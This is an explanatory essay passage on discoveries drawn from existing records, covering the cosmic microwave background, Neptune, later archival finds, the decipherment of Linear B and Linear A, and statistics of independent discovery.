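Watson and Crick used recent measurements, but other discoveries have come from records that had gone unused for years or decades. In an *archival reanalysis*, researchers search old records for something that the people who made them did not look for or did not recognise.

The cosmic microwave background is the best-known discovery that could have been made from existing data but wasn't. It is faint radiation that reaches the Earth from every direction, left over from when the universe was hot and dense. The expansion of the universe has since cooled it to 2.726 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero). Astronomers recorded its effect on a gas in 1941 and physicists predicted it in 1948, but nobody recognised it until 1965.

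### A molecule that worked as a thermometer

Thin gas between the stars leaves narrow dark lines in starlight. In 1940 the astronomer Andrew McKellar showed that one of these lines came from cyanogen (CN), a molecule of one carbon atom and one nitrogen atom. Cyanogen molecules can rotate only at certain rates, and this line came from molecules that were not rotating. McKellar predicted where another line would appear if some were rotating. Walter Adams looked for that line in the light of the star Zeta Ophiuchi, using the largest telescope of the time, and found it in 1941.

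A rotating molecule soon radiates its energy away and stops, and in such thin gas it seldom hits anything that could start it again. If radiation at temperature T keeps the molecules rotating, the number at the first level of rotation for each one at rest is:

3e^(−5.45/T)

The 3 is there because a molecule has three possible states at the first level but only one at rest. The 5.45 is the energy, in kelvin, needed to start the rotation.

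McKellar's result corresponds to about 28 rotating molecules for every 100 at rest:

T = 5.45 / ln(3/0.28) ≈ 2.3 K

Adams had judged the strengths of the lines by eye, so the ratio was crude. But Clauser, in *Measurement of the Cosmic Microwave Background by Optical Observations of Interstellar Molecules*, points out that the temperature depends only on the logarithm of the ratio. Doubling the ratio would give 3.2 K and halving it would give 1.8 K. Cooke and Welsh (2024), in *A determination of the cosmic microwave background temperature using Galactic molecules*, analysed a 1993 spectrum of the same star and got a ratio of 0.43, which gives 2.80 K. They note that McKellar's estimate was closer to the true temperature than the first direct measurement, made in 1965.

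McKellar himself doubted that a region so empty could have a temperature in any useful sense. The standard textbook on molecular spectra, quoted in Wright's *A Century of Cosmology*, gave his figure of 2.3 K but added that it had "only a very restricted meaning".

### How theorists arrived at 5 kelvin

In 1948 George Gamow, Ralph Alpher and Robert Herman were trying to explain where the chemical elements came from. They thought nuclear reactions had made the elements in the first minutes of the universe, once it had cooled to about a billion kelvin. At higher temperatures, radiation would have broken up deuterium nuclei (each a proton joined to a neutron), the first step towards heavier elements.

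When the universe doubles in size, the temperature of its radiation halves and the density of its matter falls to an eighth. Therefore:

temperature now = temperature then × (density now / density then)^(1/3)

The density during the reactions had to be high enough to produce heavier elements but low enough to leave plenty of hydrogen. Peebles (2013), in *Discovery of the hot Big Bang*, works out that Alpher and Herman must have used about 4.8 × 10⁻⁶ grams per cubic centimetre. They took the present density to be 10⁻³⁰, which gives:

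10⁹ × (10⁻³⁰ / 4.8 × 10⁻⁶)^(1/3) ≈ 5.9 K

In 1948, Ralph Alpher and Robert Herman predicted that radiation left over from the early universe would now have a temperature of about 5 K. Their figure was close to the measured 2.7 K partly by luck. According to Peebles, the density of matter printed in their paper would have given 19 K, so they must have used a different density, chosen to fit the amounts of all the elements. That fit assumed that nuclei grow by capturing one neutron after another, but the process almost stops at helium because no nucleus with five or eight particles is stable. The error in the density had a limited effect because the calculated temperature depends on its cube root, so a density wrong by a factor of 1,000 changes the temperature only tenfold. The theory therefore gave good grounds for expecting radiation a few degrees above absolute zero, but not 5 K in particular.

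### Why nobody connected the two results

Arthur Eddington had already calculated that the starlight in our part of the Galaxy carries as much energy as radiation at about 3 K would. Adams thought this agreed very well with the result from cyanogen. However, cyanogen starts rotating when it absorbs radiation with a wavelength of 2.64 millimetres, and starlight has far shorter wavelengths. Based on figures in a history by the Jodrell Bank observatory, starlight supplies less than a millionth of the radiation the molecules would need. Gamow had also heard of Eddington's figure, and thought it would be hard to distinguish starlight from the radiation he expected.

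The astronomer Fred Hoyle, who favoured a universe that had always existed, did compare the theory with McKellar's temperature, but to argue against Gamow. In a 1950 review he objected that Gamow's model would fill space with radiation much hotter than McKellar had found. Wright replies that Alpher and Herman's 5 K was perfectly compatible with the cyanogen observations. This is too generous if 5 K is exact, because at that temperature there would be as many rotating molecules as resting ones, and Adams would have seen a much stronger line. But their calculation could easily have been wrong by a factor of two. Neither side looked for slightly cooler radiation, though the mismatch was a good reason to do so.

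Alpher and Herman asked radio astronomers whether anyone could detect the radiation and were told it was impossible. The theory then fell out of favour because it could not account for elements heavier than helium and lithium, and in the 1950s Hoyle and his colleagues showed how stars could make nearly all of them.

### Noise in the receivers

Radio engineers express the noise in a receiver as a temperature. Several of them measured a little more noise than they could explain:

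| Year | Observer | Wavelength | Excess (K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 | Le Roux, France | 33 cm | 3 ± 2 |
| 1957 | Shmaonov, Soviet Union | 3.2 cm | 4 ± 3 |
| 1959 | De Grasse and colleagues, Bell Laboratories | 5 cm | 2 ± 1 |
| 1961 | Ohm, Bell Laboratories | 13 cm | 3.3 ± 3 |

None of these results is convincing alone. Their weighted average is 2.4 ± 0.8 K, almost three standard deviations above zero, so someone who had collected all four might have suspected a real signal. But averaging does not remove a shared error, and all four antennas could have been picking up heat from the ground.

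In 1959, engineers at Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the American telephone company, attributed 2 K of noise to the ground, although they had expected less than 0.1 K from it. *The Beginning and Evolution of the Universe* (2007) quotes them as calling the 2 K "temperature not otherwise accounted for". In 1961, Edward Ohm added up the noise he expected from each part of his system and got 18.9 K, but he consistently measured 22.2 K. He did not treat the difference as significant because his margin of error was just as large.

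Two Soviet theorists, Andrei Doroshkevich and Igor Novikov, searched published measurements for the radiation predicted by Gamow's theory and found Ohm's paper. They mistook his unexplained 3.3 K for the atmosphere's contribution, which was nearly the same amount and which Ohm had already subtracted. They therefore concluded that the radiation was not there.

### What the horn antenna and the cold load added

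Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson took over Ohm's antenna at Bell Laboratories to do radio astronomy. It was a horn with an opening about six metres across, and its metal sides shielded the receiver from the ground. Physics Today's *…and to Penzias and Wilson for 3 K cosmic background* (1978) puts the noise from the ground at about 0.3 K, compared with 20 to 30 K for an ordinary radio telescope. An excess of 3 K would have been very hard to see in an ordinary telescope.

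Ohm had used the same horn, so the horn cannot explain why Penzias and Wilson succeeded where he had not. Their main addition was a *cold load*, a noise source that Penzias cooled with liquid helium to a known temperature of about 5 K. They switched the receiver between the cold load and the antenna to compare the two directly, which cancelled out the receiver's own noise. Wilson recalls in *Two astronomical discoveries* that they expected about 3.3 K from the antenna, which would have made it colder than the helium. The antenna was hotter instead, and nobody could dismiss this as a small error in a long sum.

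They spent months looking for the cause. Tilting the antenna towards the horizon, where it looked through more air, showed how much noise the atmosphere contributed. They pointed it at New York in case the city was interfering, and they evicted a pair of pigeons, cleaned out the droppings and taped over the joints in the metal. The excess stayed the same in every direction and through most of a year. Penzias and Wilson (1965), in *A Measurement of Excess Antenna Temperature at 4080 Mc/s*, reported these figures:

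| Source of noise | Temperature (K) |
|---|---|
| Total, looking straight up | 6.7 ± 0.3 |
| Atmosphere | 2.3 ± 0.3 |
| Losses in the antenna | 0.8 ± 0.4 |
| Ground | less than 0.1 |
| Unexplained | 3.5 ± 1.0 |

Penzias and Wilson used an older measurement to rule out ordinary radio sources. The noise temperature of these sources rises roughly as the 2.7th power of wavelength. If they had caused the 3.5 K that Penzias and Wilson measured at 7.35 centimetres, they would have caused about 1,800 K at 74 centimetres, where other astronomers had found a minimum of 16 K in 1962.

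Penzias and Wilson still had no idea what the excess was. Penzias mentioned it on the telephone to another radio astronomer, Bernard Burke, who had heard of calculations by James Peebles at Princeton. Peebles worked with Robert Dicke, who thought the universe might repeatedly expand and collapse. Each collapse would have to be hot enough to break heavy elements back down into hydrogen, and radiation from the last one should still fill space. Dicke had reached this idea without using Gamow's work.

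In *Cosmic Black-Body Radiation*, Dicke, Peebles and colleagues (1965) proposed that the 3.5 K signal Penzias and Wilson had found was radiation from a hot early universe. They had built a receiver to search for this radiation but had no results yet. They had not predicted 3.5 K, because they did not know the density of matter in the early universe, and could say only that the temperature should be below about 40 K. Their theory also suggested what to measure next, since such radiation should have the same temperature at every wavelength.

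Within a year, three groups realised that cyanogen had already provided a measurement of the radiation at 2.64 millimetres. Clauser's group used existing photographs of spectra, which were especially useful because the atmosphere makes such short wavelengths hard to measure from the ground. The spectra gave a temperature of about 3 K, which agreed with new radio measurements at other wavelengths. Collisions with electrons can also make cyanogen rotate, so in 1941 the line gave only an upper limit on the radiation's temperature. But collisions would have heated some clouds more than others, and Clauser found much the same temperature in different clouds.

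By 1948 the published evidence was enough to suggest what was making the cyanogen rotate, but not to show that the same radiation came from every part of the sky. Receivers good enough to show this probably existed by the late 1950s. The explanation was therefore delayed mostly because researchers failed to connect ideas, and much of the delay in confirming it came about because they didn't know there was anything to look for.

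### How old positions led to Neptune

Le Verrier discovered Neptune by using theory to work out where observers should point a telescope. After William Herschel discovered Uranus in 1781, astronomers found that others had recorded it as a star about twenty times, going back to 1690. No orbit fitted even with these extra positions, and by the 1840s Uranus was about two arcminutes from the position predicted in the tables. Le Verrier calculated the unseen planet's position from the old and new positions of Uranus, without observing anything himself.

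*The contrivance of Neptune* (2016) reports that Le Verrier's letter reached Johann Galle, an assistant at the Berlin Observatory, on 23 September 1846. The director, who had a low opinion of the theory, was at home celebrating that evening. Galle and a student, Heinrich d'Arrest, compared the sky with a new star chart of the region and found an object that was not on it. The object moved against the stars, as a planet would, and was about one degree from the predicted position, according to *That Star Is Not on the Map* (2021).

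The chart mattered almost as much as the prediction. James Challis had no such chart when he searched at Cambridge that summer. He recorded Neptune twice in August but did not compare his observations in time to notice that it had moved.

Galileo had recorded Neptune in the winter of 1612–13 while watching Jupiter's moons, and Michel Lalande had recorded it in Paris on two nights in 1795. Lalande found that his two positions disagreed and assumed the difference was a mistake. After Neptune was discovered, astronomers used his observations to calculate its orbit more accurately. They found that Neptune is about 30 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, whereas Le Verrier had predicted 36 times and about twice the true mass. A heavier planet further away would have disturbed Uranus in much the same way, so the positions of Uranus were good enough to show Neptune's direction but not its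 distance or mass.

### Four later finds in old records

Since then, scientists have made many finds in stored data. Four well-known ones are:

| Find | Recorded | Recognised in the old data |
|---|---|---|
| First fast radio burst | 2001 | 2007 |
| Ozone hole in satellite data | Early 1980s | 1985–86 |
| Planet of the star HR 8799 in Hubble images | 1998 | 2009 |
| Volcanic change in radar images of Venus | 1991 | 2023 |

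A fast radio burst is a flash of radio waves that lasts a few thousandths of a second. Duncan Lorimer and his colleagues found the first one in recordings from the Parkes telescope in Australia. Most searches of such data looked for the regular pulses of pulsars, so they would have missed a single flash. Lorimer's team looked for single pulses whose lower frequencies arrived later, because thin gas in space delays low frequencies more than high ones. The burst's delay was too long for gas in our Galaxy to have caused it, which suggested the burst came from far outside the Galaxy.

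Many astronomers remained unconvinced, especially after others found somewhat similar signals at Parkes that clearly came from the ground. In 2015 researchers traced those signals to people opening a microwave oven door before the oven had finished. New observations had already settled the main question in 2013, when a team reported four more bursts from distant sources. A single recorded event, however strong, could not have shown that such bursts were a class.

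Scientists first recognised the ozone hole in measurements from the ground. Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin reported in 1985 that the ozone above their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third each spring. A NASA satellite had been measuring the same region since 1978, but its software flagged very low values as probable errors. The software kept those values, although people often say it discarded them, and NASA scientists later used them to map a hole as large as the continent. The satellite data did not show what caused the hole. In 1987 researchers flew instruments into it and found that ozone fell where a reactive chlorine compound rose, which was strong evidence that industrial chemicals were responsible.

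In 2008, Christian Marois and colleagues announced that they had found three planets around the star HR 8799 using large ground-based telescopes. David Lafrenière and colleagues then found the outermost planet in Hubble images from 1998. The star's glare had hidden it, and they removed the glare by subtracting a combination of images of other stars. Astronomers already accepted that the planet existed, but the old images showed where it had been in 1998, which new observations could not do.

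Of these discoveries, the change on Venus went unnoticed the longest. The Magellan spacecraft mapped the planet by radar in the early 1990s and imaged some areas more than once. Robert Herrick and Scott Hensley compared the images by eye and found a volcanic vent that had roughly doubled in area in eight months, to about four square kilometres. Magellan had viewed the vent from different angles, so they simulated how it would look from each side to confirm that its shape had changed. They thought an eruption was the most likely cause, but the vent's walls could also have collapsed without one. More images from 1991 cannot show which happened, though later missions could show whether Venus is erupting now.

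In these cases, a theory, a better method or a discovery elsewhere led people to look at particular records. They usually still needed new observations, unless somebody had already made the discovery by other means. This list includes only signals that somebody eventually found, so it cannot be used to estimate how many remain undiscovered.

### Searching archives by machine

A program can search an archive without anyone knowing where to look. *Identifying Astrophysical Anomalies in 99.6 Million Cutouts from the Hubble Legacy Archive* (2025) describes the largest search of this kind in Hubble's images. A program called AnomalyMatch learned from a small number of labelled examples, ranked the images by how unusual they looked, and retrained as people corrected it. It searched the archive in two to three days. The finds included 138 new candidate gravitational lenses, in which the gravity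 of one galaxy bends the light of another behind it.

With so many images, even a very low error rate produces many false alarms. Suppose the archive contains 1,000 real oddities and a program finds all of them, but also selects one in every 10,000 ordinary images. It would produce nearly 10,000 false alarms, and only about one in eleven of its selections would be real. Such programs therefore rank images for people to inspect. People can still mistake two unrelated galaxies for a lens, so astronomers usually need a new spectrum to show that one galaxy is behind the other.

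Researchers can sometimes partly check a discovery in old data against other records in the same archive. In 2025 Manuel Florez, Bing Li and colleagues used machine learning to search 15 years of ground vibrations recorded at Yellowstone, the volcanic region in the western United States. They found about 86,000 earthquakes, roughly ten times as many as the existing catalogue listed. Vibrations from an earthquake reach several instruments at different times, and those times must be consistent with a single place and time of origin. A passing lorry or a faulty sensor rarely produces such a pattern, so seismologists can reject many false detections without waiting for another earthquake.

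## What a closed body of texts yields in Linear B and Linear A

Undeciphered scripts are an unusually clean test of what people can learn from a fixed dataset, although archaeologists occasionally dig up more texts. People used Linear A and Linear B on Crete and elsewhere in the Aegean more than 3,000 years ago, and nobody will write another tablet in either script. Scholars cannot ask the scribes what a sign meant, or dictate a sentence to see how they would spell it. Seismologists who doubt a detection in old recordings can wait for the next earthquake, and heating metals in a laboratory helped explain the lines in starlight, but no laboratory experiment can show what a sign meant.

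Arthur Evans began finding inscribed tablets at Knossos in 1900. Michael Ventris deciphered Linear B in 1952. Linear A is the older script and shares most of its signs with Linear B, but its language is still unknown.

### Counting signs and sorting words

The number of different signs in a script is good evidence of how it works. An alphabet needs a sign for each consonant and vowel, while a syllabary needs one for each syllable. *A Systematic Review of Computational Approaches to Deciphering Bronze Age Aegean and Cypriot Scripts* (Braović, Krstinić et al., 2024) gives a limit of about 36 signs for alphabets and a range of 40 to 90 for pure syllabaries. Linear B has about 87 signs that spell words, so it is probably a syllabary. It also has more than 100 signs that stand next to numbers and show what the scribe was counting, such as men, horses or chariots.

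Alice Kober, a classicist at Brooklyn College, refused to begin by guessing the language. She recorded how often each sign occurred, where it came in a word and which signs it came next to, filling about 180,000 cards cut from scrap paper. She found sets of words that began alike and ended differently, as words do in Latin. Here are two sets of this kind, with each sign replaced by its modern catalogue number:

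| | First form | Second form | Third form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word A | 70-52-12 | 70-52-41-36 | 70-52-41-57 |
| Word B | 03-28-05 | 03-28-37-36 | 03-28-37-57 |

In word A the third sign changes from 12 to 41 when the ending changes. Kober realised that a stem can end in the middle of a sign. If English used a syllabary, "Mexico" might be *me-xi-co* and "Mexican" *me-xi-ca-n*. The signs for *co* and *ca* would look unrelated, but they would share a consonant. By the same reasoning, 12 and 41 share a consonant, and so do 05 and 37. Since both words take the same endings, 12 and 05 should share a vowel, and 41 and 37 another:

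| | First vowel | Second vowel |
|---|---|---|
| First consonant | 12 | 41 |
| Second consonant | 05 | 37 |

Drawing this grid doesn't require knowing the sound of any sign. Kober published one with ten signs in 1948. She thought the endings marked grammatical cases, but they turn a place name into an adjective, as "-an" does in "Mexican". Her mistake didn't affect the grid, because it depends only on where the endings join the stem.

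### From the grid to Greek

Ventris, an architect who had worked on the script since his teens, extended the grid to most of the signs. A grid helps so much because it replaces many separate unknowns with a few shared ones. In the modern version, 59 signs fill a grid of five vowels and twelve consonants, with an extra row for vowels on their own. There are 59! ways to match 59 signs to 59 syllables, so picking the right one takes about 266 bits. Once every sign is in its proper row and column, only the labels are missing, and they take:

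log₂(12! × 5!) ≈ 36 bits

Ventris's own grid had gaps and mistakes, so it helped him less than this.

He then had to guess some sounds. Sign 08 often began words, which suggested a vowel, perhaps *a*. Signs 06 and 37 looked like *na* and *ti* in a later script from Cyprus that scholars could already read. The grid put sign 30 in the same row as 06 and the same column as 37, which made it *ni*. Ventris also suspected that some words in Kober's sets were Cretan place names, because they appeared on tablets from Knossos but not from Pylos, on the Greek mainland. One such word, 08-73-30-12, now read *a-?-ni-?*. Knossos had a port called Amnisos, so he tried *a-mi-ni-so*.

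That makes 12 *so*. With 37 as *ti*, the small grid above then forces 41 to be *si* and 05 to be *to*. Word A ends in *so*, and the larger grid gave its first two signs as *?o-no*, so it was probably *ko-no-so*, Knossos. Word B ends in *to* and turned out to be *pa-i-to*, Phaistos. Ventris had little freedom to adjust these readings, because changing one sign would have changed every other sign in its row or column.

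Place names do not show what language people speak, because they can come from another language, as Mississippi's does. But when Ventris applied the same sound values to other words, many of them came out as Greek, although he had expected a language related to Etruscan. On BBC radio on 1 July 1952, he announced that the tablets "must, after all, be written in Greek" (Judson, *The Undeciphered Signs of Linear B*). John Chadwick, who soon became his collaborator, had thought the idea preposterous.

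Most of the delay in deciphering Linear B came from slow publication of the tablets. Evans had thousands but published only a selection, in 1935. Kober worked from about 200 inscriptions until 1947, when she visited Oxford and copied many more by hand. The first tablets from Pylos appeared in print only in 1951. The decipherment came about 50 years after the excavation at Knossos, but one year after the publication of the Pylos tablets.

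Ventris had values for only about two-thirds of the signs when he spoke on the radio. Judson reports that nearly a sixth still have no certain value, mostly because they occur too rarely. Further study of the existing tablets may never settle some of these values.

### The tripod tablet

Many scholars worried that Ventris had fitted his solution to the tablets he already had, because his spelling rules were loose. The sign *ka* could stand for *ka*, *ga* or *kha*, and scribes left out *l*, *m*, *n*, *r* or *s* at the end of a syllable. Such a sign has 3 × 6 = 18 possible readings, counting those with no omitted consonant, and a word of three such signs has 18³ = 5,832. Someone determined to find Greek words could find many by chance.

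In June 1952 the American archaeologist Carl Blegen's team dug up a tablet at Pylos in two pieces. Nobody could read it until conservators had cleaned it the following year. Blegen then tried Ventris's values on it:

| Reading | Greek meaning | Picture and number beside it |
|---|---|---|
| ti-ri-po-de | tripods | tripod, 2 |
| ti-ri-po | tripod | tripod, 1 |
| qe-to-ro-we | four-handled | vessel with four handles, 1 |
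| ti-ri-o-we-e | three-handled | vessel with three handles, 2 |
| a-no-we | without handles | vessel with no handles, 1 |

Blegen wrote to Ventris that it seemed too good to be true and asked whether coincidence could be ruled out. Arthur Beattie, a classicist in Edinburgh, argued that it could not, because the spelling rules allowed so many readings. He later accused Ventris of having seen the tablet beforehand. Blegen answered that the tablet had been in a locked box until late July, after Ventris had announced his solution, and had been illegible anyway.

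Beattie's complaint about the spelling rules was reasonable, but it does not explain why "four-handled" appears next to a picture of a pot with four handles. The pictures show what the words should mean, whatever the spelling rules are. Ventris had not used this tablet to work out his sound values for the signs, so it tested them as well as an experiment could have.

### What scholars can read in Linear A

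Braović and colleagues count 1,370 documents in Linear A, with about 7,400 signs in total, or between five and six per document. Words average 3.3 signs, so the collection has at most about 2,200 words. Most of the texts are accounts. The longest has about 119 signs, according to *Longest Known Linear A Inscription* (2025), a post on the language blog languagehat. It is on an ivory object from a religious building at Knossos, and its discoverers think it was ceremonial.

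Linear A has 97 distinct signs, and 64 of them reappear in Linear B with slight changes. These signs probably kept their sounds, at least mostly, because the word *pa-i-to* also appears in Linear A, on tablets from a site close to Phaistos. If so, people can pronounce much of Linear A without understanding it.

The numbers, which are decimal, are easier to interpret. One tablet lists six words, each followed by the number 1, then *ku-ro* and the number 6, so *ku-ro* must mean something like "total". The Biblical Archaeology Society's *Is Linear A Semitic?* describes how Ventris and Chadwick also identified four words for vessels (*qa-pa*, *su-pu*, *ka-ro-pa* and *su-pa-ra*) because a picture of a pot follows each one. Scholars have also worked out values for the fraction signs. In all these cases they found the meaning from arithmetic or a picture, without relying on the sound of the word.

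Linear B in 1950 seemed a harder problem than Linear A does today, because scholars knew neither its sounds nor its language. The language turned out to be Greek, which they already knew. For Linear A, they know most of the sounds but have not identified the language. Braović and colleagues quote a list of proposed relatives that includes Hittite, Luwian, Sanskrit, Greek, Semitic and Basque. Since such different languages can all seem to fit, the texts rule out few candidates.

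### How much text is enough

In 1949 the mathematician Claude Shannon worked out roughly how much coded text leaves only one sensible solution. He called this length the *unicity distance*:

unicity distance = log₂(number of possible keys) / redundancy per sign

*Redundancy* is the number of bits by which the language makes each sign more predictable than a random one. A cipher that swaps the 26 letters of English has 26! possible keys, or 88 bits. English letters have about 3.2 bits of redundancy each, so about 28 letters should be enough to determine the key.

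Matching 87 Linear B signs to 87 syllables takes log₂(87!) ≈ 440 bits. If each sign of text has one or two bits of redundancy, a reader who knew the language would need between 220 and 440 signs of text. Linear A's 97 signs take 505 bits, or about 250 to 500 signs of text. If the 64 signs it shares with Linear B kept their sounds, the other 33 take only 123 bits. Linear A has 7,400 signs of text, which would be enough for someone who knew the language to find the sounds.

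The formula is only a rough guide even for ciphers. *Revisiting Unicity Distance* (2024) finds that it does not match the point at which English substitution ciphers become unambiguous. The formula also assumes ordinary prose, whereas lists of names are much less predictable, and it does not account for damaged tablets or signs that occur only once.

A text can be long enough to decipher and still go unsolved for decades. *The Solution of the Zodiac Killer's 340-Character Cipher* (2024) cites an estimate that 152 characters were enough to determine the answer to a message that a murderer sent to a newspaper in 1969. The message had 340 characters, but nobody solved it until 2020. For those 51 years, people had enough data but lacked the right idea about how he had scrambled the text and the computing power to test it.

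The formula assumes that the language is known, which is its most serious omission for Linear A. Matching just 1,000 unknown words to 1,000 known meanings would take about 8,500 bits, some seventeen times as many as matching all the signs to sounds. A related language would supply most of those meanings. Without one, scholars have to infer them from context, and a list of names and quantities provides very little.

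A 1974 calculation by the archaeologist Elizabeth Barber allows for this. As she explains in Language Log's *Decipherment of Linear A* (2023), there is too little Linear A to prove a decipherment if its language is unrelated to any we know, and barely enough if it has a known relative. When there is too little text to prove a decipherment, she adds, nobody can disprove one either. Her example is the Phaistos Disc, a clay disc from Crete with 241 stamped signs of 45 kinds. By Shannon's formula, the text might be long enough for someone who knew the language to decipher. But people choose a language as well as the sounds, and they have "deciphered" the disc many times in incompatible ways.

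Structure is easier to detect than meaning. *Reconstruction of Geometric and Structural Aspects of Undeciphered Messages by Information-theoretic Methods* (2026) reports that a model trained on one face of the disc could make predictions about the other. It scored 0.76, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and still scored 0.70 without the pairs of neighbouring signs that the faces share. The study describes its results as exploratory and does not translate any words.

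### Machine decipherment

A program that matched Linear B to Greek appeared in 2019. Luo, Cao and Barzilay (2019), in *Neural Decipherment via Minimum-Cost Flow*, gave a neural network a list of words in a lost language and another in a known relative. It had to pair up *cognates*, words that descend from the same ancestor. The researchers built in four assumptions about how languages change:

- Matching characters occur in similar contexts.
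- Characters in cognates rarely change order.
- Each word usually has one partner.
- Related languages share a good many cognates.

The program paired 84.7 per cent of 919 Linear B words correctly when every word had a Greek partner in the list. A harder test, which resembles Ventris's use of place names, used a Greek list of only 455 names. About half the Linear B words then had no partner, and accuracy fell to 67.3 per cent. These results are impressive for a program given no sample translations.

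But the program started with much of what Ventris had to discover. The researchers specified Greek as the related language and took the words from a modern Linear B lexicon, leaving out uncertain translations. The results also depended heavily on built-in assumptions. On Ugaritic, a relative of Hebrew, the program got 65.9 per cent right, but this fell to zero when Luo and colleagues removed the rule about character order.

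Linear A lacks a known related language, the input that mattered most. In 2021 Luo and others published a method that also estimates which known language is closest. It identified the right relatives for Gothic and Ugaritic, but for Iberian, an undeciphered language of ancient Spain, it found no strong evidence for Basque, the favourite candidate. For Linear A, a program that can report no match is more useful than one that always returns a best match.

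Language models have made it easier to search the texts. *AI Engineer Claims to Have Cracked Linear A* (AI Clambake, June 2026) reported that Tom Di Mino, a self-taught engineer, reads Linear A as an extinct Semitic language. The article's author knows him socially. Di Mino used Anthropic's Claude Code to write programs that search and cross-reference the inscriptions, but according to the technology site Stuff, he compared the languages himself. He proposes sounds for 40 signs and meanings for 408 words. Experts at Rutgers and Cambridge were reviewing the work in June.

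Di Mino's main step concerns the word *a-ta-i-\*301-wa-ja*, part of a formula that recurs on religious objects. The sound of the sign \*301 is unknown. He reads it as *na*, which gives the Semitic root *n-w-y*, "to dwell". Semitic roots usually have three consonants, but he was free to choose the first one here, and Hebrew has several roots of this shape. With *r* the root means "to drink one's fill", which would suit an offering of drink at least as well. With *q* it means "to hope", and with *l* "to join". A meaning that fits a prayer is therefore weak evidence for *na*.

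Semitic is a respectable guess for the language of Linear A. Cyrus Gordon argued for it in the 1950s, partly because the vessel names resemble Semitic ones. A commenter on Languagehat's *Solving Linear A* reasonably objects that the ancient Semitic languages are so alike that characteristic patterns should have shown up by now. A similar dispute has begun over the Indus script of ancient South Asia, where a preprint claims to have decoded the language, according to National Geographic's *Has Indus Script Really Been Cracked?* (2026).

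Di Mino says his work also gives the sounds of five undeciphered Linear B signs, which may be the easiest part of his claim to check. Those signs occur in Greek texts, so specialists can see whether his values produce Greek words that make sense in context. To test the 408 Linear A words, he would need a newly excavated text like the tripod tablet, with pictures or sums that show what the words should mean.

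## Whether delays in discovery reflect missing data or missing ideas

Ventris deciphered Linear B one year after the Pylos tablets were published, but Balmer found his formula 17 years after Ångström published the wavelengths it fits. A writer can support almost any view of what delays discovery by choosing which cases like these to cite. Counts across many discoveries are less open to this kind of selection, though they have their own biases.

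### Discoveries that several people made

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. The list includes the first parallax of a star, the prediction of Neptune, the periodic law and natural selection. The sociologist Robert Merton had found 261 examples by 1961, according to (Roughly) Daily (2025). He observed that people had independently noticed the pattern of multiple discovery many times since at least the early nineteenth century.

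If several people make the same discovery at about the same time, after a long period in which nobody did, something they all needed had probably just arrived. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, suggests that discoveries become almost inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough people are paying attention to the problem. The missing input could have been a concept, an instrument or interest in the question, so simultaneous discovery does not show that data had been missing.

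Merton had made a bolder claim in 1961. The University of Turku's *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes him as saying that all scientific discoveries are "in principle multiples", so that only discoveries made by one person need special explanation. His claim is hard to test, because one can always suppose that someone else was about to make the same discovery. Merton admitted that historians usually know who solved a problem but not how many others worked on it and failed.

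The 1922 list also includes discoveries made many years apart. One entry credits a theorem about hexagons to Pascal in 1639, Maclaurin in 1719–20 and Bessel in 1820. A spread of 181 years does not suggest that something needed for the discovery had just become available.

### How soon a second discoverer should follow

Suppose everything a discovery needs is available from some date, and from then on the chance of somebody making it is λ each year. The first discoverer then takes 1/λ years on average. Because the chance stays the same, the second discoverer takes another 1/λ years on average. If the chance is 1 in 30 each year, the first discovery should take about 30 years, and the second about 30 more.

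A long wait followed by a quick second discovery is therefore suspicious. Under these assumptions, the probability that the second wait is no more than 1/k as long as the first is:

1 / (k + 1)

Copernicus gave astronomers a reason to look for stellar parallax in 1543. Ogburn and Thomas list three people who measured it, all in 1838. If astronomers had had everything they needed since 1543, and had been equally likely to succeed at any time, the probability of a second result within a year of the first, after a wait of 295 years, would be 1 in 296. They had clearly lacked something they needed, which was precise enough instruments.

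The periodic table gives a less obvious answer. Scerri (2015) counts at least six people who found a version of it within seven years, ending with Mendeleev in 1869. But Chemistry World's *Period of discovery* reports that the chemistry already known 25 years before Mendeleev held enough information for the table. If chemists had been equally likely to find it in each of those 25 years, the chance that all five of Mendeleev's predecessors and rivals would fall in the last seven is:

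(7/25)⁵ ≈ 1 in 580

Something else was evidently missing until about 1860, most likely Cannizzaro's argument about atomic weights, so this cluster suggests that the delay reflected a missing idea.

The assumption of a constant rate often fails. If the number of people working on a problem doubles every 15 years, there are sixteen times as many after 60 years. The second discovery should then follow much faster than the first, even if nothing was missing. Roots of Progress' *When should we be surprised that an invention took “so long”?* lists other things that affect the rate of invention, including how quickly researchers communicate, the size of the market and social taboos. One reader objected that social restrictions could explain any delay, which is a fair criticism unless someone can measure those restrictions separately.

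Publishing a discovery also prevents most other people from making it independently, because they hear about it and stop trying. Suppose the average wait for a second discoverer would be 30 years, but news of the first reaches everyone within three. Fewer than one discovery in ten would then have a second discoverer, and the two would always come within three years of each other. We would therefore expect to find a list of near-simultaneous discoveries even if most discoveries could easily have come decades later.

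Unpublished discoveries avoid this problem. Cavendish found the inverse-square law of electric force in the early 1770s and Ohm's law of electrical resistance in 1781, but published neither. Charles-Augustin de Coulomb published the first in 1785, and Georg Ohm published the second in 1827. Darwin thought of natural selection 20 years before Wallace, and the two are the usual example of simultaneous discovery only because Darwin had not published. These gaps of roughly 12, 46 and 20 years suggest that even after one person makes an important discovery, it can take a long time for a second person to make it.

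### How often somebody else was close

Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?* that lists of multiple discoveries show that they happen but not how often. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2 per cent said somebody had already beaten them to the result they were working on. If respondents were halfway through their projects on average, the figure for a whole project would be about 2.5 per cent. A study of structural biology, where researchers deposit their models of proteins before publication, found that separate teams had worked on the same or closely related proteins in 2.9 per cent of cases. Two inventors formally disputed who came first in only about 0.02 per cent of American patents.

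Clancy then asks what would happen if a researcher dropped an idea. If somebody else had a constant 2 to 3 per cent chance of publishing it each year, the probability that nobody would do so for 20 years is between:

0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.54 and 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67

The average wait would be 33 to 50 years. The calculation treats all ideas alike, but Clancy thinks independent discovery is more common for ideas that people know will be important. The figures are therefore a poor guide to general relativity but a reasonable one to ordinary results. Everything needed for most ordinary results may be available for decades without anyone else using it, often because nobody has the time or a reason to try.

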